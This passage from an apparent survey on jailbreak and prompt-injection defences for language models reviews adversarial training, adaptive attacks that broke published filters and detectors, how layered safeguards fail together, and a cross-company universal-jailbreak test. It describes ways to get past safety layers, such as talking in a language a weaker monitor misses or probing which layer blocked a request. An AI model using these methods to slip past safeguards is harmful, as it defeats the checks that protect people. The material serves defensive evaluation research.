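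Paulus and colleagues report that their defender became both more helpful and harder to attack than the original model. They keep the attacker's prompts close to normal text and rely on perplexity filters to catch gibberish. A developer who trains a model this way therefore still needs such a filter or separate tests against optimised suffixes.

Other projects mostly change how the attacker explores. An attacker that finds one trick may keep using it, so *DACE* (2026) rewards the attacker for spreading its attempts evenly over a grid of strategies. *CHASE* (2026) gives its attacker no jailbreak templates to imitate. A defender trained on that attacker's prompts had StrongREJECT scores 43.2% lower on average under five attacks it hadn't trained on. It also resisted every GCG and PAIR prompt in one benchmark, though these prompts were static and not adapted to the defender. *ACEA* (2026) points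 out that there is no shared setup for testing any attacker against any defender, which makes it hard to say which of these methods is best.

### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the training loop

Most of these results depend on whether the attacks could adapt to the model during training. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks only has to recognise those, which isn't enough when an attacker searches for new ones at every training step.

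Liu and colleagues tested this directly on Qwen2.5 14B. They trained one version of the defender on a fixed set of prompts and the other against the changing attacker. They also trained both versions on ordinary conversations. The first three rows of the table show how often jailbreak prompts from three benchmarks got a harmful answer.

| Test | Original (%) | Fixed prompts (%) | Changing attacker (%) |
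|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

Training against a changing attacker helped on the first two benchmarks but not on the third, a set of well-known handwritten jailbreaks. The version trained on fixed prompts had looked nearly perfect during training, which Liu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. A developer who tests a model on the same kind of attacks it trained on may therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

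Training the defender also makes the attacker's prompts more varied. When an attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86% of its prompts used the same tactic. When the defender learned to resist, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of them.

Liu and colleagues then tried three attacks that respond to the model's answers or search for a prompt that works. The table shows their success rates before and after joint training.

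| Attack | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | 51.8 → 45.2 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 17.0 → 10.5 |
| X-Teaming (long conversations) | 88 → 62 | 88 → 80 | 76 → 66 |

The method roughly halved PAIR's success on two of the models, but X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so the defender was never trained against an attacker who builds up a request over several turns. The improvement of "up to 95%" in the paper's summary matches the result for plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1, where harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. That improvement is real, but it is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

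The effect on over-refusal varied with the model and the set-up. Llama 3.1 answered 98.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before training and 93.6% after, but only 52.8% when the two parts didn't reason privately before writing. A Llama version whose refusals had been removed beforehand went from 99.2% to 80.6%. Anyone who uses joint training should therefore measure refusals of harmless prompts for each model and each change to the set-up.

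A good test of any such method is to train a new attacker against the finished model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this for each combination of model and defence, training the attacker on 15 harmful requests and testing it on 85 others. The paper also reports that the defence cut the success rate of fixed attack templates on Qwen3 8B from 62.6% to 0%. The newly trained attacker is needed to test whether the defence also works on attacks other than those templates.

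### Joint training at OpenAI

The largest published use of joint training concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that trained against a varied group of defender models, using as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It keeps the attacker separate from the models it releases, for much the same reason that Paulus and colleagues give.

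GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed on 0.05% of what the company calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no sign in its tests that the model had begun to refuse more harmless requests.

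The 0.05% figure comes from tests with GPT-Red, the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, though in new scenarios. OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better.

Adversarial training also suits prompt injection better than it suits jailbreaks. In a prompt injection attack, the user has asked for something legitimate, so every training example has a correct result, just as an image has a correct label. Someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous information may have a good reason or a bad one, so the trainer has to decide which requests the model should refuse before training it to refuse them. Success against prompt injection is therefore encouraging evidence for adversarial training, but it doesn't show that the same amount of training would stop jailbreaks.

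OpenAI also retrains models when it discovers new attacks. After automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI released an update with a new adversarially trained model. This process resembles the inner and outer steps of Mądry and colleagues' method, but each round takes far longer, and users remain exposed until the update arrives.

### Model size and training computation

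There is much less evidence on scaling for language models than for CIFAR-10. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not predict how well they resisted jailbreaks. The models came from five developers and differed in many ways besides size, so the result mainly shows that developers can't assume a larger model will be safer.

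Joint training may work somewhat better on larger models. Across nine measures of how well Qwen2.5 avoids harmful answers, the average relative improvement was 33.4% with 3 billion parameters, 39.5% with 7 billion and 44.7% with 14 billion. Three models from one family are too few to fit a curve like Bartoldson and colleagues'. The trend also doesn't hold for every attack, since X-Teaming's success fell by 30% on the smallest model but only 13% on the largest.

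More computation seems to help too, but the evidence is indirect. Over six months, OpenAI used more computation to train stronger attackers, and each new GPT model was more robust than the one before. The models also changed in other ways, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the attackers.

The extra computation is manageable. Self-RedTeam took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, mostly because the attacker had to write new ones, while each step of adversarial training for images takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. However, the defender only learns to resist the kinds of prompts that the attacker writes.

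## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

A defence that stops one attacker's prompts may still fail against another's, whether it relies on training, filtering or rewriting. Passing a large number of known attacks doesn't show that it will withstand a new one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a system that fails one time in a billion would almost certainly pass a million random tests, but attackers search for the input that makes it fail. A useful test therefore has to include a serious attempt to break the particular defence, which image researchers took years to learn how to do.

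### Defences that stall the search

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail and the measured accuracy stays high, although pictures that fool the classifier still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. The gradient may be missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the pixel values. It may vary between runs because the defence alters each picture at random. Or it may become too large or too small to use, which can happen when a defence runs a network many times in a row.

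Rounding is the easiest case to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier $f$ reads the picture. Changing a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. But the rounded picture $g(x)$ is still close to the original $x$. The tester can therefore run the real defence forwards and pretend, when computing the gradient, that the rounding step isn't there:

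$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This gradient is slightly inaccurate, but following it for enough steps still leads to an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that use randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. For defences that repeat a computation, they searched only among pictures that the repeated step leaves unchanged, so they didn't need its gradient.

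Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist an attacker with full access, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

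One of the broken defences resized each picture at random and added a border of random width. Its inventors' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they called a more thorough attack "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on small colour pictures. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding made the network less robust because the inventors had trained it on a weak attack.

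The inventors could have noticed the problem, because attacks prepared on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, while their own attack with full access had left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as one of five warning signs. The last column of the table adapts them to language models.

| Warning sign with images | Why it is suspicious | Counterpart with text |
|---|---|---|
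| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | A longer search should do at least as well | A short search beats a long one |
| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | Extra information shouldn't hurt the attacker | Suffixes found on another model beat suffixes optimised on the defended one |
| An attack with no limit on the changes sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the whole picture | Success stays low even after the tester loosens the filter's threshold |
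| Random changes work where the search finds nothing | The search should have found them | Repeating or randomly rewording the request beats the search |
| A larger limit on the changes doesn't raise success | More freedom shouldn't hurt the attacker | Allowing more queries or more tokens doesn't raise success |

If any of these five is present, the attack needs work before anyone draws conclusions about the defence, but even if none is, the attack isn't necessarily good.

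### Adaptive tests that were too weak

The share of researchers who tested their proposed image defences against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences based on different ideas, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. They got past all 13 and found that most gave no protection at all.

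They needed no new techniques to do this. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking how the new defence differed. Another was to optimise the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can produce an attack that fails. The usual loss for optimised suffixes is inconsistent because it rewards suffixes that make the model start to agree, and a model can agree and then write nothing useful.

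Their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. They tried to attack the whole defence at once, or found the one or two components it depended on and attacked those. No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard. It has no settings to tune, so a researcher can't weaken it by choosing them badly. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD, the standard step-by-step attack. They begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress slows. The third looks for the smallest change that changes the predicted label, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients.

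One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss, which can fail for a purely numerical reason. If $z_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$, $p_i$ the resulting probability and $y$ the correct label, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_i$ is nearly 0. All the terms become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single label. The classifier is as easy to fool as before, but PGD stops working. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published defence, where dividing the scores by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate result. Their replacement loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

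Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and say researchers should add attacks of their own.

### How the Maryland study measures up

Jain and colleagues ran adaptive tests, which many later researchers did not. But they generated all their suffixes with one optimiser, GCG, and one computing budget. They acknowledged this, writing that the perplexity filter succeeded "with currently available optimizers".

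In their results, the adapted attack sometimes did worse than plain harmful requests, which the filter always let through. In those cases an attacker would have done better by leaving out the suffix, so the search for a suffix had failed, and its failure is weak evidence that the filter is strong. Boreiko and colleagues later confirmed this doubt by getting a different attack past the same filter.

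There was already evidence that text attacks could miss weaknesses. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), published a few months before the Maryland study, reported that the best text attacks of the time failed on problems where the researchers had made sure a successful adversarial input existed. GCG appeared the following month and was much stronger, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. But the same check is useful for any attack, because an attack that misses inputs known to exist can't show that a model has none.

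Jain and colleagues' use of a single attack budget is harder to judge. Athalye and colleagues think it makes no sense to limit the attacker's computation artificially. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one, they don't count the first as more secure. That is reasonable for attacks that take seconds, but less so for text attacks that take hours. Even if computation matters, a result at one budget doesn't show whether the attack's success rate has levelled off or would keep rising with more computation. Jain and colleagues could have learned more by repeating some tests with ten times the budget.

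### Twelve language-model defences and four kinds of attacker

By 2025, most researchers who proposed defences for language models were using fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier. They tested 12 published defences in four groups:

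- Prompting defences add text to the prompt, for example to mark which parts the model should trust.
- Training defences teach the model to resist attacks. One of the three is circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful content.
- Filtering defences use a separate detector.
- Secret-knowledge defences hide a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

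Nasr and colleagues also used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, like GCG. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote an attack, received the result and a score, and improved over many sessions. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a group of over 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so not every attacker was tested against every defence.

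The table gives the main results for the automated attacks.

| Defence | Group | Tested against | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 95 or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 95 or more |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100 |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100 |
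| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96 |
| Protect AI Detector | Filtering | Prompt injection | 90 or more |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | Prompt injection | 90 or more |
| Model Armor | Filtering | Prompt injection | 90 or more |
| PIGuard | Filtering | Prompt injection | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | 95 |

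The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For example, only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against MetaSecAlign. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which AI agents do office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data they read.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

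### What the fixed attacks missed

Nasr and colleagues also ran a fixed attack and the automated search on the same AgentDojo cases. The table shows the results for two models and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
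|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have measured an attack success rate of 0% even for a defence that does nothing. The search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases.

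Spotlighting appears to help GPT-5 Mini, but not Gemini. The search ran once per case and its results vary a lot between runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini, but nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed.

The defences didn't make attackers work much harder either. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, the largest increase for any defence. These medians leave out the searches that failed, so they understate the effort needed to attack the better defences.

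### How far these results reach

The results are strong evidence against the original claims, but they cover prompt injection much better than jailbreaks, because only RPO and circuit breakers were tested against jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites separate confirmation for circuit breakers from Schwinn and Geisler, who reached 100% success on both released models after three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack alters the model's embeddings, so it needs full access to the weights.

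Readers also can't use the success rates to rank the 12 defences, because the tests differed. The rates don't show how many of a company's actual attackers a filter would stop, because Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on how much computation an attack could use. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader system.

Their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Many real services return only a refusal or an answer, which gives an attacker less information. The human competition is closer to normal use, but its rates are hard to interpret. In one task, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when MELON was added to one version of Gemini, but rose from 1.9% to 2.4% on one version of GPT-5. With PromptGuard, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on another Gemini model. A detector is unlikely to make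 attacks easier, so differences in the participants' skill and effort probably explain much of these increases.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed by design in most of their test cases. Such defences work only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

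### Newer comparisons from 2026

Several teams have since compared static and adaptive attacks, mostly for prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences and an undefended model on AgentDojo. For each, they compared the success rate of the most successful static attack with that of the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

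The increase may be somewhat too large because, to save computation, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, but ran the static attacks on all 420. They also trained a defence in which the model checks at each step whether its next action follows from the user's request. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. However, those attacks had no access to the model's weights, and nobody outside the team has reported trying to break the defence. The 12 earlier defences were in roughly the same position before Nasr and colleagues tested them.

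*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that meet misleading pop-ups while browsing the web. Attacks that adapted over at most ten rounds per page succeeded about 92% of the time on average. However, most of the defences had already failed against fixed pop-ups, so adaptation mattered most for the few that had seemed to work. For one type of agent, the attack success rate against SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, rose from 15.9% to 80.6%.

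They also retrained one detector on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack, but raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the test. The rates they give for the detector before retraining come from the fixed attack, so the perfect result after retraining appears to come from the fixed attack too.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. It ran over 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, ten per round. After 25 rounds, no defence had failed completely, but in longer runs every defence that relied on a language model's judgement did fail, as the table shows.

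| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Repeating the rules at the end | 277 |
| Filtering the output | None in 500 rounds |

The failures came suddenly, often after a long period in which almost nothing leaked. A short test, or one that stops when the attack seems to make no progress, would have missed them.

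The experiment recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks against output filtering, but its design favoured the filter. The filter blocks any answer that contains text from the system prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak only if such text appears word for word. If the model had revealed a secret in altered form, the filter might have missed it, and the scoring program would have too. Filtering jailbreaks is also much harder than filtering secrets, because harmful instructions can take any wording, while the developer knows the secret strings in advance. Most of the team works at Swept AI, a company that the paper recommends for this kind of testing.

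A more limited study supports the same conclusion. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against rules in ordinary program code. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The study used one weak model and one handmade attack, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger, optimised attack has yet to be tried. Checking actions also does little against a jailbreak meant only to produce harmful text.

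*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares 30 published jailbreak attacks on ten models. The attacks aren't adapted to each model, but they differ enough to show that protection is uneven. On GPT-5.1 the average success rate was 29.5%, with six attacks at 0% and one at 94%. GPT-OSS-120B had a much lower average of 9.1%, and half the attacks never worked on it, but an attacker would choose the one that succeeded 82% of the time.

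### An evaluation procedure

The following steps combine advice from Athalye and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues, adapted to jailbreaks.

1. Write down the threat model and a claim that a test could refute. An example is "An attacker who knows the design but not the filter's weights, and makes 1,000 queries per request, gets answers to at most 5% of requests." Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't learn it from queries. A random key may meet both conditions, while a filter that takes weeks to retrain meets neither very well.
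2. Freeze the defence, including its thresholds. Measure its false-positive rate and its effect on ordinary answers before attacking it, and use the same version throughout.
3. Measure attack success without the defence. Include plain harmful requests, repeated as often as the attacker may try, and a varied set of published jailbreaks. Drop any attack that fails on the undefended model from the evidence for the defence.
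4. Check that each search works. Run it on the undefended model and on a deliberately weakened copy of the defence, such as a filter with a very loose threshold. If it fails there, repair it first.
5. List the parts of the defence and write down how each might fail. Attack the complete system, then concentrate on the parts it depends on most. Make sure that the score the search optimises rises only when the attack gets closer to useful harmful content.
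6. Use at least two automated searches that work in different ways, and adapt both to the defence. Have skilled people attack it too, with full details of the design. Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it is weak.
7. Raise the budget until success levels off, then continue for a while, because some defences fail suddenly. Look for the five warning signs.
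8. Combine the results for each request. If one attack works on the first 50 of 100 requests and another on the other 50, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets all 100 answers. Check a sample of the answers by hand.
9. Let outsiders attack the system, and pay them for success. Give them an easy way to query it.
10. After any change to the defence, return to step 2 and design new attacks. Rerunning the old ones only tests whether the change fixed the weaknesses already found.

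A small team can't do all of this at full scale. It should probably test fewer requests and put more effort into each attack, because averaging over thousands of weak attacks gives little evidence of how the defence would handle a strong one.

### What a report of robustness must state

Someone who reads a claimed success rate needs enough information to judge how hard the testers tried. At a minimum, a report should state:

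- the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, including whether the attacker saw a filter's scores;
- the exact version of the model and the defence, with thresholds, system prompt and sampling settings;
- every attack that the testers tried, including those that failed, and how they adapted each one;
- the number of queries, the computation, the working hours and the money spent;
- the success rate without the defence, for the same requests and budget;
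- the success rate of the strongest attack and of all attacks combined, as well as any average;
- the judge that scored the answers, and how many answers a person checked;
- the false-positive rate and the loss in answer quality for the same version.

Evaluations should report success rates for several numbers of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The single-attempt figure alone would be misleading, even as a basis for estimating the others. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some cases are evidently much harder to break than others. The arrangement of attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing both the number of attempts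 and their arrangement reversed the order of two jailbreaks in a ranking.

Researchers should publish their code and let others query the defence, but they have reason to hold back some test prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers can train on open prompts and optimise against open judges, which raises scores without making models more robust. Researchers can still describe how they chose the hidden prompts and give outside testers access to them.

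If every attack fails, the report should still give an upper limit on the attacks' success rate. With no successes on 300 randomly chosen requests, the true rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the attacks tested. No such limit can be calculated for attacks that nobody tried, so a report can claim at most that named testers, with a stated budget, failed to break the defence.

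## Combining defences in deployed systems

Large developers rarely rely on a single defence. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines a model trained to refuse, classifiers around that model, and later checks for misuse. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer, so an extra layer helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack only 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 5% still get through. More generally, if each filter misses a share $m$ of attacks and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

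$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both filters (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of successful attacks. False alarms also accumulate. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless requests, the two together block between 1% and 2%.

A developer can estimate the correlation between two filters' misses from a collection of known attacks, but the estimate holds only for similar attacks. Suppose 25 of 10,000 old attacks get past both filters. An attacker who finds one of the 25 can use it repeatedly, and for that attacker the combined miss rate is close to 100%. An adaptive search makes this worse because it targets inputs that every layer misses.

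One trick can also defeat several layers at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. If that monitor checks both prompts and answers, both checks fail. Using different models for different layers may not prevent this. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that also worked directly on leading commercial systems.

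Layers are more likely to make different mistakes if they examine different things. This is probably why Anthropic's probe, which reads activations, worked so well with a classifier that reads text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) recommends that developers also monitor the model's hidden reasoning. A model has to follow a user's style instructions in its answer but not in its reasoning, so an attacker who gets it to disguise the answer may leave the reasoning readable.

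### What a blocked request reveals

Suppose a system has three independent layers and each lets through one in 100 of the attacker's candidate prompts. An attacker who learns only that a prompt failed needs about a million attempts on average. If the system also shows which layer blocked the prompt, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Getting past the first layer takes about 100 attempts. The attacker then keeps the part that worked and changes the rest, and may need only about 300 attempts in total. Real layers are harder to beat one at a time, since a change that gets past one can trigger another, but knowing which layer blocked a prompt can still save an attacker a great deal of work.

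The way a request fails may reveal which layer blocked it. An error before the first word suggests a filter on the prompt, an answer that breaks off suggests a filter on the output, and a polite refusal usually comes from the model itself. Timm and colleagues tested the models from outside but could still count the requests that each company's system rejected before the model wrote anything.

A developer could hide the difference by returning the same message after the same delay, but then honest users would not know what went wrong. Claude Fable 5 tells users when a classifier has blocked a request and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. For a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic at first planned to weaken the answers without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.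 A reasonable compromise is to tell users that the system blocked their request, but not which layer blocked it or how close the score was to the threshold.

### Four companies' models under the same attacks

Developers usually test their own systems in their own ways, which makes layered systems hard to compare. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a test in which it ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote new versions because companies often block the exact published prompts. The techniques can form over 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

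The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team tested each combination in three stages:

1. It tried the combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if at least half succeeded.
2. It tried 24 new requests in that domain, again requiring at least half to succeed.
3. It tried all 72 requests in the domain and called the combination a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeeded.

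The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain. The costs are for random search.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tuned them to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

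The averages of $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, although most attackers need only one. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests each candidate on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success. Outside biology, this attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

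The jailbreak counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that its automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The team didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The companies seem to have put more effort into filters for biology than for most other domains. The table gives the share of technically detailed harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak, that each system rejected before the model began to answer.

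| Type of request | Grok 4.5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Claude Fable 5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6 | 97.2 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Chemical | 38.9 | 2.8 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8 | 0 | 100 | 19.9 |
| Explosives | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.6 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80.6 |

Other layers of defence can stop these attacks when early blocking doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected few chemical requests at this stage but had no universal jailbreak in that domain, so its other layers must have stopped the attacks. Grok rejected many more requests at this stage but still failed to stop the attacks.

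The comparison leaves out harmless requests, which matters for Fable 5, whose classifiers at first blocked almost every biology question.

### How a search that finds nothing gives a cost

The figure of $14,200 comes from a standard statistical argument. Suppose a share $q$ of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The probability that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

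$$(1-q)^{1000} \approx e^{-1000q}$$

This falls to 5% when $1000q = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. So if $q$ were above 0.3%, the search would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one jailbreak. At $q = 0.3\%$, an attacker has to test about 334 combinations on average to find one. The bound is this number times the cost of testing a combination, so $14,200 corresponds to about $43 per combination.

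The bound is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. At $q=0.3\%$, the chance of finding a universal jailbreak among the first 100 combinations is 26%, at a cost of about $4,300. The published bound is also the same wherever the random search found nothing, including Grok's biology safeguards, so it mostly reflects how far FAR.AI searched and can't be used to rank the systems that share it.

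More importantly, the bound applies only to random search through this particular set of techniques, so it doesn't establish $14,200 as the cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because a separate search against each model would have been too expensive, although they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems. The UK institute's automated attack, described earlier, took months to develop but then beat Anthropic and OpenAI classifiers on earlier systems with a few hundred dollars' worth of queries.

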